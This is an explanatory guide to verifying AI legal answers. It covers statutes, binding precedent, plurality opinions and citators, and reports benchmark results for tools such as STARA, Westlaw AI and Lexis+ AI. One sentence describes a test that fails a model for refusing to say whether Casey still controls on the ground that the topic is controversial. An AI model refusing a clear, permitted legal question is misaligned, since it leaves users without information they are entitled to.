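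A statute often leaves a number, a form or a procedure to an agency, and the checker then needs the regulation too. She reads the regulation as it stood on the same date as the statute, because the agency may not have updated the regulation after the statute was amended. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts no longer accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute merely because it is reasonable.

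The last step in checking a state statute is to search federal law, which can override it. David Egelhoff had named his wife as the beneficiary of his life insurance and pension plan through his job at Boeing. They divorced, and he died about two months later without changing the forms. A Washington statute automatically cancelled such designations on divorce, so his children claimed the money. In *Egelhoff v. Egelhoff* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held that ERISA, the federal statute on employee benefit plans, preempted Washington's rule for these plans, so his former wife was entitled to the money.

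ERISA expressly supersedes state laws relating to employee benefit plans. Express preemption is the easiest kind to find, because a checker can search the federal statutes in the same field for "supersede" or "preempt". She can also search for clauses like § 927 that preserve state law. Implied preemption has no such wording, so she has to look for court decisions about the state statute or about similar statutes in other states.

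### A system that reads whole codes

Following every definition and cross-reference by hand takes a long time. *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford system that automates part of the work. The Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) produces statutory surveys, which are lists of every provision on a given subject. It first divides a code into passages of about 1,000 words. It then attaches to each passage the headings above it, the definitions of terms that appear in it, and the missing opening or closing words of any sentence that the division has split. A keyword filter selects several thousand candidates, and a language model compares each one with the user's description. STARA's coverage includes the U.S. Code, the federal regulations and the statutes of all 50 states, according to RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

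One provision in the researchers' examples refers to cost savings from moving agencies into "the Corporation". An ordinary retrieval system fetched the neighboring paragraphs, none of which identified the Corporation. STARA attached the definition, which names a federal development finance agency. It also attached the opening words of the sentence, which show that the paragraph lists the contents of a plan the President had to send to Congress.

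The researchers measured how much this context helped by asking the model to find every federal crime in the U.S. Code. With only the raw text, 58% of the provisions it selected were crimes. Better instructions raised that to 76%, adding the missing parts of sentences raised it to 96%, and adding headings, definitions and cross-references raised it to 98%. The model also had to describe the conduct, severity and penalty for each crime. In a sample, 28% of its descriptions were complete and correct at first, and 76% were with the full system.

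STARA found 99.8% of the 1,469 criminal provisions on the best earlier list, plus 514 that the list had missed. The 99.8% may be too high. The people who compiled the list searched for typical phrases, and STARA's filter also uses keywords, so both methods could miss the same unusually worded crimes. Among general tools, Google's Gemini Deep Research found 14% of the listed crimes and OpenAI's Deep Research found 4%. Westlaw's survey tool found 7% and also listed 121 provisions that do not exist.

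People miss provisions too. Two San Francisco city employees spent about two hours searching part of the city's code for the sections that set up its commissions. One found 21 of the 35 known commissions, and the other found 30.

### Fifty states and a flawed answer key

Lawyers at the U.S. Department of Labor spend about six months on each edition of a comparison of the states' unemployment insurance laws. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) turned the comparison into a benchmark called LaborBench. Afane and colleagues put 1,647 of its yes-or-no questions to STARA, Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys and Lexis+ AI. One question was whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefits. Precision and recall in the table refer to the "yes" answers.

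| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Best ordinary RAG system from the earlier study | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after correcting the answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Westlaw AI answered "yes" far too often, and Lexis+ AI missed most of the provisions it should have found. Its answers also depended on how many states the user selected. On 24 questions, 12 answers changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all states at once, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

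The correction in the last row came from checking STARA's apparent mistakes against the statutes. STARA answered "yes" in 181 cases where the Department's tables had no such provision, but in 135 of those the provision existed and the lawyers had missed it. For example, the tables listed only financial hardship as a reason California may excuse a worker from repaying benefits. The statute also excuses workers who were not at fault if recovery would be unfair, and workers whose employer induced the overpayment. The lawyers probably missed such provisions because states word the same idea differently and sometimes place it in a definition or a cross-reference.

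Afane and colleagues rechecked only STARA's errors in full, so the 92% is not comparable with the commercial tools' scores. But even if Westlaw AI had answered "yes" in all 135 cases, its accuracy would have risen only to about 66%. Westlaw AI was at a disadvantage because its 300-character limit on questions forced the researchers to cut most of the explanation that the other systems received. Some of the researchers had also helped build STARA. The test covered one field of law, and the commercial tools may have changed since.

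A checker should look for confusion between related concepts, which caused many of the errors. To decide who qualifies for benefits, states look at a worker's wages over a "base period", usually four calendar quarters, and many allow a different period for anyone whose wages fall short. Texas lets people who were ill or injured use earlier quarters, and Lexis+ AI wrongly treated that as the general alternative. Westlaw AI cited four Alaska provisions to show that the state could deduct overpaid food stamps, but none authorized the deduction. They covered child support, arrangements between states, overpaid unemployment benefits and the food stamp program's own collections.

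Exceptions caused trouble when they were narrower than they first appeared. A Utah provision stops the agency from recovering its lawyers' fees and costs when the agency caused an overpayment. A hurried reader could take it to cancel the debt, but the worker still has to repay the benefits.

STARA also made this kind of mistake. It answered that Wyoming had another base period, when the statute only allows a commission to define one by regulation. Many of STARA's other errors came from expired rules still in the code, such as a Michigan benefit formula for claims from before October 2000. The benchmark's questions did not specify whether such rules counted, so some of the labels marking these answers as errors are debatable. A checker can avoid the problem by putting the date in the question.

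STARA also missed 69 provisions, 24 of them on two questions, mostly because the keyword filter had removed sections with unusual wording before the model read them. In Utah, Oregon and Nevada, the rules on looking for part-time work are in regulations or agency policy. STARA did not search those, so its "no" for these states meant only that it had found nothing in the statutes.

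## Working out what a precedent decides and whom it binds

An AI system that writes "the court held X" is usually claiming both that the judges decided X and that the court hearing the user's case has to follow that decision. These two claims need to be checked separately.

### Testing a claim that a court held something

The checker first finds out whose words the claim comes from. Judges summarize each side's arguments and the ruling of the court below, often before rejecting them, and any dissents follow in the same document. U.S. Supreme Court opinions also come with a syllabus, a summary that usually includes a passage beginning "Held". A court official writes the syllabus for the reader's convenience, and it is not part of the opinion, according to a notice in *Hughes v. United States* (2018). The syllabus is a useful guide to a long decision, but the checker has to take the holding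 from the opinion.

AI tools confuse a court's own views with those of the parties or a lower court. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognized players' full rights in the digital goods they made in the online game Second Life. The court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game. The tool also attributed to the Alaska Supreme Court the view that patients cannot recover for emotional harm from a misdiagnosis unless they were physically injured. That was the trial court's ruling, which the Alaska Supreme Court had reversed.

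Software made the same mistake with French decisions. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) describes a system trained to detect when a court relies on a statute without citing it. Of the 66 passages the system wrongly flagged, 37 contained the statute's wording, but the court had not applied the statute. The wording often came from a party's claim or a contract.

Next, the checker writes down the legal question the court had to answer and the answer it gave. Recording only who won is not enough, because that gives later courts no rule to apply. When Liu and colleagues instructed a model to extract holdings, they listed outcome words such as "affirming" and "reversing" as signs that a phrase was not a holding.

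Then she asks whether the court needed the statement to reach its result. An old test is to reverse the statement and see whether the court could still have decided the case the same way. If it could, the statement is probably dictum. The Third Circuit's footnote in *Michael Owens* on the deadline for § 1981 claims is dictum, because Owens had missed both possible deadlines. The footnote is accurate, but an answer should cite *Jones* instead, because the Supreme Court had to decide the deadline question in that case.

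A claim can also attribute a holding to a court that left the point open. For example, an AI might write that "*Patterson* held that the old § 1981 did not cover dismissals". The Supreme Court did not decide that point in *Patterson*, though it later treated the point as clear.

The test fails when a court gives two independent reasons for its result. Reversing either one would not change the result, so both would count as dicta. In *Woods v. Interstate Realty Co.* (1949), the Supreme Court rejected that conclusion and treated each ground as binding. Dicta can be worth citing, as long as the answer labels them correctly.

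### When no opinion has a majority

Sometimes most of the judges agree on who wins but not on why. The opinion with the most support on the winning side is then called a *plurality* opinion. The line listing the votes usually shows whether an opinion is a plurality. The author of a plurality opinion typically "announced the judgment of the Court", whereas in *Hughes*, Justice Kennedy "delivered the opinion of the Court".

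*Freeman v. United States* (2011) was a decision of this kind. Federal judges consult the Sentencing Guidelines, which give a range of months based on the crime and the defendant's record. If the Sentencing Commission lowers a range and applies the change to past cases, a judge may shorten a sentence that was "based on" the old range. According to Justia's *Freeman v. United States* (2011), Freeman, whose charges included possessing crack cocaine with intent to distribute, had made a type of plea agreement that binds the judge to a specific sentence once she accepts it. The justices disagreed about whether such a sentence is based on the range or on the agreement.

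| Opinion in *Freeman* | Justices | When the prisoner can ask for a shorter sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 4 | When the range was a relevant part of the judge's reasoning |
| Sotomayor, agreeing only with the result | 1 | When the agreement itself relies on a range |
| Dissent | 4 | Never |

Freeman's agreement did rely on a range, so he won by five votes to four.

Lower courts turned to *Marks v. United States* (1977) to work out what the Court had held. According to MTSU's *Marks v. United States*, the defendants in the case had transported obscene material and wanted to be judged by the looser definition of obscenity in force at the time. That definition came from *Memoirs v. Massachusetts* (1966), and no more than three justices had ever supported it at once.

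The Court ruled that the three-justice opinion in *Memoirs* was the law even though it lacked a majority. According to the text on FindLaw, when no single rationale has five votes, the holding is the position of those who "concurred in the judgments on the narrowest grounds". Two other justices in *Memoirs* thought the Constitution protected all obscene material, so the three who thought it protected only some had taken the narrower ground.

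The federal appeal courts disagreed about how to apply this rule to *Freeman*. Nine of them, counting the Eleventh Circuit in Hughes's own case, followed Sotomayor's opinion. The D.C. and Ninth Circuits held that no opinion controlled, because her reasoning was not a "logical subset" of the plurality's. If an agreement relied on a range but the judge approved the sentence for unrelated reasons, only Sotomayor's test would let the prisoner ask for a reduction. The two courts adopted the plurality's reading because they found it more persuasive.

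The Congressional Research Service's *What Happens When Five Supreme Court Justices Can't Agree?* distinguishes a "reasoning" approach to *Marks* from a "results" approach. Courts using the reasoning approach look for a rationale that the justices shared, while courts using the results approach look for an opinion that would produce outcomes most of the justices accepted. Critics object that the results approach can make an opinion binding even though most of the justices disagreed with it. One example is an opinion by Justice Sotomayor that none of the other eight justices joined.

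The disagreement affected Erik Hughes, who had agreed to 180 months in prison for drug and gun crimes. His sentencing range was 188 to 235 months, and the Commission later lowered it to 151 to 188. Because his plea agreement did not mention a range, the Eleventh Circuit, applying Sotomayor's test, held that he could not ask for a reduction, though he could have under the Ninth Circuit's reading.

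The Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3 on June 4, 2018. It held that a sentence under this kind of agreement is "based on" the range if the range was part of the framework the judge relied on in imposing the sentence or accepting the agreement. Sotomayor joined the majority, though she still found her own reading of the statute the most convincing. She acknowledged that her separate opinion had contributed to prisoners being treated differently in different circuits.

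The Court agreed in *Hughes* to decide both a sentencing question and how to apply *Marks*, but it settled the first and found the second unnecessary to decide. *Brief of Professor Richard M. Re as Amicus Curiae* (Re, 2018) had even raised the question of abandoning the *Marks* rule. Because *Hughes* left the application of *Marks* unsettled, if an AI system cites another plurality decision, the checker has to find out how the courts in the relevant circuit have read it.

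She also has to be careful with sources about such a decision. The case page for *Freeman v. United States* on SCOTUSblog, a website that covers the Court, calls Sotomayor's opinion "controlling", as most appeal courts did before *Hughes*. In the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript of the argument in *Hughes*, a lawyer tells the justices that *Freeman* has no effect as precedent. A retrieval system could find that statement on the Court's official website, but it is only one side's argument.

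### Broad readings, narrow readings and distinguishing

Even a clear majority opinion can support more than one rule. Here are three readings of *Hughes*, from narrow to broad:

- A prisoner can ask for a reduction if the judge calculated the range and called the agreed sentence compatible with it, as Hughes's judge did.
- A prisoner can ask if the range was part of the framework the judge relied on.
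- A prisoner can ask whenever the judge calculated a range.

A prosecutor might argue for the first, because those were the facts before the Court. The second is the Court's own wording. The third is wrong. Judges must calculate a range in every federal case, but in *Koons v. United States*, decided the same day, the Court held that five prisoners could not get reductions because their judge had discarded the calculated ranges in favor of mandatory minimum sentences and credit for helping prosecutors.

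*Hughes* explains why *Koons* had a different result. A court *distinguishes* a precedent when it accepts the precedent as law but finds that different facts justify a different result. An AI answer that applies *Hughes* to a new prisoner therefore has to show that the judge relied on the range. It should also describe the result accurately. The Court held that Hughes was eligible for a reduction but left the trial judge to decide whether to give him one.

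Models are good at listing factual differences between cases but poor at judging which ones matter. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* using generated trade-secret disputes. They counted a difference as a distinction if the new case lacked a fact that had helped the winner of the old case, or had an extra fact that favored the side that lost the old case. A distinction was significant if no other fact could fill the gap it left in the comparison.

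Suppose a company lost an earlier case partly because it had revealed its secret in a public forum. A company that never did so can argue that its case is different. That argument is weak, though, if the company revealed the secret to outsiders during negotiations, since that also suggests it failed to protect it.

All the models listed the differences perfectly in 253 pairs of cases. When they had to find every significant distinction, the best reasoning model was right on 34% of the pairs and the worst on 11%. An answer counted as wrong if it missed or added one distinction, and the researchers supplied the facts and the rules, so the scores do not show how these 2025 models would do with real opinions. The models tended to write more reasoning for wrong answers than for right ones, so a long analysis does not indicate that a comparison is sound.

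A checker can compare a precedent with the user's case herself by listing the facts the earlier court relied on and marking the ones both cases share. For each fact the user's case lacks, she asks whether the court's reason for its rule would still apply.

### Which courts have to follow the decision

The weight of a decision depends on which court is hearing the new case. Suppose only one court has held that a worker has four years to sue under § 1981 over a dismissal. The table shows how much weight that decision would have in two trial courts in Philadelphia.

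| Court that decided it | In the federal trial court | In the Pennsylvania trial court |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Supreme Court | Binding | Binding |
| Third Circuit, published opinion | Binding | Persuasive |
| Sixth Circuit | Persuasive | Persuasive |
| Pennsylvania Supreme Court | Persuasive | Binding |
| Another judge of the same federal trial court | Persuasive | Persuasive |

The second row shows that Pennsylvania's courts do not have to follow the Third Circuit's reading of Section 1981, even though it is a federal statute, because nobody can appeal from those courts to the Third Circuit. The last row means that an answer has no binding authority if it relies only on a federal trial court's decision, however well reasoned that decision is.

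**Conflicts between appeal courts.** When federal appeal courts disagree, each trial court follows its own circuit until the Supreme Court settles the matter. At the end of 2003, for example, a dismissed worker in Ohio had four years to sue under § 1981, while one in Pennsylvania had two. An answer that states one national rule during such a conflict is wrong in at least one circuit. If the user's own circuit has not ruled, the question is still open there, even if several other circuits agree. Two panels of the same court also sometimes conflict, and in most circuits the earlier decision then prevails.

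State systems have their own rules. In California, a published decision of any district of the Court of Appeal binds trial courts throughout the state. If decisions from two districts conflict, the trial judge may choose which to follow.

**Unpublished decisions.** A federal rule lets lawyers cite any unpublished federal decision issued since the start of 2007, but it doesn't make those decisions binding, and appeal courts generally treat them as persuasive at most. One exception is the Fifth Circuit's unpublished opinions from before 1996, which are precedent there. California forbids lawyers to cite most unpublished opinions of its own appeal courts. Search tools don't always make a decision's status clear. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a judge who never existed, it offered an unpublished trial-court ruling by someone else, which only one decision outside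 that case had cited.

**Federal courts applying state law.** When federal courts apply state law, for instance in a suit between citizens of different states, they follow the state's highest court. If that court has not ruled on the issue, they predict how it would rule. A prediction by the Third Circuit binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania until the state's law becomes clearer, but it does not bind Pennsylvania's own courts.

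A federal court's prediction about state law can be wrong. In *Berrier v. Simplicity Manufacturing* (2009), the Third Circuit predicted that Pennsylvania would adopt a newer set of rules on defective products. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court declined to adopt them in *Tincher v. Omega Flex* (2014). If an answer about state law cites only a federal decision, the checker should look for a later ruling by the state's courts.

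Other common-law countries rank their courts in a similar way. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) notes, for example, that the UK Supreme Court can bind the High Court, but not the reverse. It also describes an exception for a decision made *per incuriam*, meaning that the court disregarded a binding precedent.

The AI tools that Magesh and colleagues tested made basic errors about the hierarchy of courts. Westlaw's tool reported that a Nebraska Supreme Court decision had reversed the U.S. Supreme Court's *Millbrook v. United States*, which a state court cannot do on a question of federal law. The Nebraska decision did not cite *Millbrook*. In a case about interest on lawyers' trust accounts, the tool gave a three-judge panel's holding as the Ninth Circuit's, although the full court had overruled the panel. Lexis+ AI presented the standard a Nevada trial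 court used to award lawyers' fees as the standard for appeal courts reviewing such awards.

A checker can catch errors like these by writing the court, the type of panel and the publication status beside each case, then comparing them with the court that will hear the dispute.

### How well models pick out holdings

Most tests of this skill use CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 multiple-choice questions based on real opinions. American judges often follow a citation with a short note in brackets, such as "(holding that…)". In each question, one of these notes is hidden, and the model must pick it from five options. The other four are similarly worded notes about different cases.

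In *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, Arvin (2025) tested eight models. The best, GPT-4o, scored 0.744 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. When all eight models chose the same option, that option was right 92% of the time. When they split between two options, accuracy fell to 58%. Arvin suggests that those questions may be more ambiguous or more complex.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the best score by October 2026 was 88%. In practice, though, the correct authority may not be among the documents a tool has found. To imitate this, Demir replaced the correct note in 1,670 questions with one about another case and added the option "none of these" to every question. The six text-generating models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of the questions with no correct holding.

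Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30% of those questions, but it also rejected the correct holding in 26% of the questions that included it. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of all questions, and accepting its answer only when a decision model agreed cut that to 9.4%. This also raised the share of questions sent to a person even though the correct holding was there, from 3.0% to 12.7%. That is probably a good trade for legal work.

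These scores are weak evidence of how well a model reads a decision, because the model sees only a passage from the later opinion, not the cited case. Demir mostly used small, cheap models with little reasoning, so stronger ones may do better. The strongest models he tested also picked the right holding about three-quarters of the time from the citation alone, so they had evidently learned many of the cases in training.

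Tests on whole judgments are rarer. *HKJudge* (2026) uses Hong Kong judgments labeled to show what the court found, how it reasoned and what it ruled. Language models did noticeably worse than the human experts at this labeling, even after extra training.

### Whether a holding has one right description

A multiple-choice test assumes that each case has one correct holding. Some lawyers accept this, because judges write down what they decided, often after the words "we hold", and a careful reader can find it. Courts rely on this view when they punish lawyers for misstating a case.

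Others think later courts partly determine what a case held. Karl Llewellyn told law students in *The Bramble Bush* (1930) that courts read unwelcome precedents strictly to escape them and welcome ones loosely to build on them, and that both methods are legitimate. Magesh and colleagues note a related view, that law is an "essentially contested" concept, and warn that some questions have no definitive answer in any set of documents. In the French study, the human annotators had disagreed about 45 of the 66 passages that the software got wrong.

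*Freeman* supports the second view, since eleven appeal courts studied the same three opinions and reached two incompatible conclusions about what they established. But competent lawyers who disagree about how far a rule extends may still agree that many descriptions of it are false. Nobody could defend the claim that *Freeman* had lost, for example, or that the dissent was the law. Most of the errors that Magesh and colleagues describe are crude ones like these.

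A simple right-or-wrong score can therefore mislead. In 2017, whether a prisoner could seek a sentence reduction when his plea agreement mentioned no sentencing range depended on where he was. The answer was no in Atlanta and yes in San Francisco, so an answer key with only one correct answer would have marked an accurate statement of local law as an error. CaseHOLD has a related problem, because its key records how one later judge described a case, and another judge might have described it more narrowly.

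It is better to grade against a named court and date, and to add a third label, "contested", for points on which courts or qualified reviewers disagree. An answer on a contested point passes if it reports the disagreement and fails if it presents one side as settled. The grader should use the label only when she can cite a decision or a reasoned argument on each side, so that it doesn't become an excuse for vague answers.

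## Checking whether a precedent is still good law

A company that makes handbags asks an AI system whether it may set a minimum price at which shops sell its bags. The system says no, because section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids every contract in restraint of trade and the Supreme Court applied this rule to minimum resale prices in *Dr. Miles Medical Co. v. John D. Park & Sons Co.*, 220 U.S. 373 (1911). This answer misstates federal law, because the Court overruled *Dr. Miles* in 2007. It is wrong even though the case is real, the system describes its holding accurately, and Supreme Court decisions on federal law bind every court in the country. Reading the 1911 opinion would not reveal the error, so a checker also has to find out what courts and legislatures did afterwards.

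### How a decision loses force

A decision can lose its force if the losing side appeals and a higher court *reverses* or *vacates* it. Vacating a decision cancels the judgment but does not necessarily decide the case the other way. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that about 7.8% of lower-court decisions end in reversal. That risk was one reason the designers of the paper's research tool had it search old briefs and internal guidance instead of all case law.

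A court *overrules* a decision when it rejects the decision's rule in a later, separate case. Only the same court or a higher one can do this. An express overruling is usually easy to recognize, as when *Dobbs* overruled *Casey* on abortion. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) uses that change in a test question, which asks whether *Casey*'s "undue burden" standard still controls in 2026. A model fails if it presents the old standard as current law. It also fails if it refuses to answer because the subject is controversial, since the current law on that point is clear.

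An implied overruling, in which a later decision contradicts an earlier one without saying that it overrules it, is harder to identify. The Supreme Court has told lower courts to keep following any of its decisions that directly controls a case, even if its later decisions have undermined the reasoning. In *Albrecht v. Herald Co.* (1968), for example, the Court banned agreements on maximum resale prices. By 1996 Judge Posner of the Seventh Circuit thought *Albrecht* was wrong and inconsistent with newer cases, but he still applied it. The Supreme Court overruled *Albrecht* a year later in *State Oil Co. v. Khan* and said he had been right to follow it until then. An answer in 1996 that treated *Albrecht* as already overruled would therefore have misstated the law.

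A federal appeals court's own precedents are less secure. In the Ninth Circuit, a three-judge panel may depart from an earlier panel's decision if a later Supreme Court decision is clearly irreconcilable with it, even if the Supreme Court never mentioned the earlier case.

When a decision settles several issues, one holding can stop being good law while the others remain valid. A legislature can also override a decision by changing the statute it applied, as Congress did to part of *Goodman* in 1991.

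Other kinds of negative treatment, such as distinguishing, leave a decision standing. A court that criticizes a precedent may still have to follow it. When a court in another state declines to follow a decision, the decision keeps its force in its own state.

### Minimum resale prices since 1911

Dr. Miles made medicines and had wholesalers and retailers sign contracts that fixed minimum prices. John D. Park & Sons, a wholesaler, refused to sign and obtained the medicines at cut prices by persuading other dealers to break their contracts. Dr. Miles sued and lost because the Court held the contracts invalid. Later courts treated the decision as a *per se* rule, under which a minimum price agreement was illegal whatever its effect on competition.

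Congress then limited the rule without overturning it. The Miller-Tydings Act of 1937 added an exemption to section 1 for minimum price agreements on branded goods in states that allowed them. In 1951 the Supreme Court held that the exemption did not let a state enforce those prices against retailers who had refused to sign, so Congress passed the McGuire Act in 1952 to allow it. Congress repealed both exemptions in 1975.

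The next change began when Leegin, which made Brighton belts and handbags, stopped supplying a Texas shop because it sold Brighton goods at a 20% discount. The shop's owner sued, and a jury awarded $1.2 million, which the trial court tripled under the antitrust statutes. The Fifth Circuit affirmed because *Dr. Miles* still bound it. In *Leegin Creative Leather Products v. PSKS* (2007), the Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four and overruled *Dr. Miles*. Courts now judge minimum price agreements under the *rule of reason*, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. For example, a guaranteed margin may encourage shops to train staff and display goods well, but it can also help retailers collude to keep prices high.

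| Year | What changed | Minimum price agreements under federal law |
|---|---|---|
| 1911 | *Dr. Miles* | Illegal |
| 1937 | Miller-Tydings Act | Legal for branded goods where a state allows them |
| 1952 | McGuire Act | States may also enforce the prices against retailers who did not sign |
| 1975 | Congress repeals both exemptions | Illegal everywhere |
| 2007 | *Leegin* | Legal unless the harm to competition outweighs the benefits |

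No court overruled *Dr. Miles* between 1937 and 1975, yet an answer that relied on it alone would have been wrong in many states. The decision regained its full force when Congress repealed the exemptions. The repeal also removed the 1937 wording from section 1, so the statute's basic ban reads today much as it did in 1911. Comparing the 1911 and current texts would therefore not reveal the change that *Leegin* made.

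Justice Breyer argued in dissent that Congress had repealed the exemptions in 1975 on the understanding that *Dr. Miles* would then make these agreements illegal again, so the Court should leave the rule alone. The majority replied that Congress had withdrawn permission for the agreements without writing a ban into the statute, which left the question to the courts. A checker reasoning from the legislative history in 2006 could have found either argument convincing, but *Dr. Miles* was still the law until the Court ruled.

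*Leegin* also applied to earlier conduct. An amended statute usually governs only later events, but when the Supreme Court overrules a precedent in a civil case, it normally applies the new rule to the parties before it. Once it does, other courts must apply that rule to pending cases. Leegin had stopped supplying the shop several years before the decision, while *Dr. Miles* was in force, and it still got the benefit of the new rule.

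A simple "yes" would also be wrong for the handbag company, because an agreement can still fail the rule of reason and state antitrust law may be stricter. In 2009, Maryland amended its antitrust statute to classify any contract that sets a minimum resale price as an unreasonable restraint of trade. The Kansas Supreme Court held in *O'Brien v. Leegin* (2012) that Kansas's statute also banned such agreements outright, regardless of the federal rule. The Kansas legislature replaced that ban with a reasonableness test the following year, so citing *O'Brien* for the ban today would repeat the mistake about *Dr. Miles* at state level.

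The corrected answer is that federal law allows the company's plan if it does not unreasonably harm competition, that Maryland forbids it, and that the company has to check the law of each other state where it sells. The citing decisions listed for *Dr. Miles* lead directly to *Leegin* but may not lead to Maryland's statute, so the checker has to look for the statute in the state's code.

### When an overruled case has supported others

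When a court overrules a decision, it also raises the question of whether the cases that relied on that decision are still good law. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld a federal pollution rule that allowed a whole factory to count as one source of emissions. The Court's method became standard, and federal courts applied it in thousands of cases. If a statute was unclear, they accepted any reasonable reading by the agency that administered it.

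*Loper Bright* (2024) overruled *Chevron* and ended its method for interpreting statutes, but Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Court was not calling into question earlier decisions that had relied on *Chevron*. Their holdings that particular agency actions were lawful still count as precedent, including *Chevron*'s own holding about the Clean Air Act. Reliance on *Chevron* is not by itself a sufficient reason to overrule one of them.

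An AI system can therefore wrongly describe the *Chevron* method as current law, or wrongly tell a user that a 1995 decision upholding a regulation is bad law because the court used the method. To check either claim, the checker separates the earlier court's result from its reasoning. The result stands unless something else has displaced it, but the reasoning no longer supports deferring to an agency's reading of a different provision.

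*Leegin* overruled *Dr. Miles* and so weakened the cases that depended on it. A lower-court decision that condemned a minimum price agreement under the per se rule no longer supports the claim that such agreements are automatically illegal under federal law. The checker has to read the overruling opinion itself to learn how far its effects extend.

### How citators are built and what their labels mean

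Nobody could find every later decision citing a case just by reading new opinions. In 1873, Frank Shepard started selling lists of citing cases, printed on gummed slips that lawyers pasted beside the opinions in their books. His lists became Shepard's Citations, and Westlaw introduced a similar service, KeyCite, in the 1990s.

A citator links each new opinion to every case it cites. Someone then has to judge how the later court treated each earlier case. Shepard's and KeyCite rely on human editors to update or verify a case's status, according to Legaltech Monitor's *New Citators from vLex and Paxton* (2024). Shepard's takes its labels from a fixed, ranked list of phrases, while KeyCite draws on the language of the citing opinion, according to Kirschenfeld's *Yellow Flag Fever* (2016). The two services can therefore describe the same treatment differently, even if both descriptions are fair.

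Each service also puts a colored signal on the case as a whole. The table follows the descriptions in LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal™ vs. Westlaw® KeyCite®* (2026).

| Meaning | Shepard's | KeyCite |
|---|---|---|
| No longer good law | Red | Red flag |
| Validity questioned | Orange | No separate flag |
| Some or possible negative treatment | Yellow | Yellow flag |
| Positive treatment | Green | No flag |
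| Significant analysis by later courts | Blue | No flag |

Colors can mean slightly different things elsewhere. The University of Queensland's *Using Citators to see Judicial Consideration* explains an Australian scheme in which yellow can mean that an appeal court "varied" a decision, affirming part of it and reversing the rest.

Shepard's also warns that a case is "At Risk" if it cited a decision with approval or without comment and that decision was later overruled (LexisNexis, 2025). The warning would be useful for a decision that relied on *Dr. Miles*. But many decisions that relied on *Chevron* also fit this description, even though *Loper Bright* preserved their results. A checker therefore has to treat the warning as a reason to read further.

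### Reading a warning for the point it concerns

A citator signal attached to a whole opinion does not show whether the problem affects the proposition in the AI's answer. *Chevron* has been overruled, so a citator with one signal per case would mark it as bad law even for someone citing its Clean Air Act holding. A University of San Diego law school handout tells students who see a red flag to work out which point of law is no longer good law, and says they may not use the case for that point.

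The checker can work through a citator report in this order:

1. Open the direct history and look for any reversal or other change on appeal.
2. Open the list of negative treatments and filter it by headnote. Headnotes are the publisher's numbered summaries of the points in an opinion.
3. Read the passage in each remaining decision that discusses the case. Note the court, whether the words come from the majority, and whether it had the power to overrule.
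4. Write down what is left of the case, for example "overruled on the method, still good for the Clean Air Act holding".

Most negative treatments are minor. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) analyzed 239 citing relationships, nearly all of them negative. "Distinguished" was an acceptable label for 132 of them. A court had reversed or overruled the earlier case, or recognized that it was no longer law, in only 30. Rejecting an AI's citation because the case has a yellow flag would therefore usually be a mistake.

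A missing flag is weak evidence too. Paxton's *Citations and AI Citator*, the help page for a newer product, warns that a missing badge means only that the software did not flag the case, not that it verified the case. Midpage, another AI citator, analyzes a later court's treatment of a case only if that court's view carries authority, such as when a court cites its own earlier decision. This avoids many irrelevant warnings, but criticism from a court in another jurisdiction appears only as an unlabeled citation.

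If a 2005 decision contradicts one from 1985 without citing it, a citator that only tracks citations won't link the two. The software company Filevine has an AI citator meant to find such pairs. According to Legaltech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026), the user highlights a passage in an opinion, and the software follows citations to the case and also searches for opinions with similar reasoning. Language models then describe any conflict.

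Filevine's product manager, John Rizner, confirmed that a lawyer who checks one passage at a time might validate one holding without learning that a court had reversed the case on another. The collection also contained no statutes or regulations when the product launched, so a search of it could not have found Maryland's 2009 amendment directly.

### How often citators are wrong

The best-known test of citators is eight years old. Paul Hellyer, a law librarian, started with 73 Ninth Circuit decisions from January 1984 and collected every later citation to them that Shepard's, KeyCite or Bloomberg Law's BCite had labeled negative. He then read the opinions to judge each of the 357 citing relationships himself.

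All three citators agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 (15%) of the 357 relationships, and they agreed on the type of negative treatment in only 40. According to Legaltech Monitor, Shepard's missed or mislabeled 33% of the negative relationships, KeyCite 38% and BCite 72%.

Many of these errors would have done little harm. LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?*, a review of the study, notes that the missed treatments were in unpublished decisions, which lawyers can often ignore. But the sample also included four cases that the Supreme Court later overruled. Each citator described at least one of these overrulings as something milder, and one did so for three of the four. Some of the mistakes then led to errors in the labels of other cases.

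Hellyer collected only negative treatments that at least one of the three citators had labeled, so he could not count those that all three had missed. The real rate of omissions is therefore somewhat higher than he measured. But he judged the relationships himself, and lawyers can disagree about whether a court "criticized" a case or merely "questioned" it. He pointed out in response that the citators contradict one another as well as him. He wrote that citators can be reliable or idiosyncratic, "but they can't be both," in a passage quoted in Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026).

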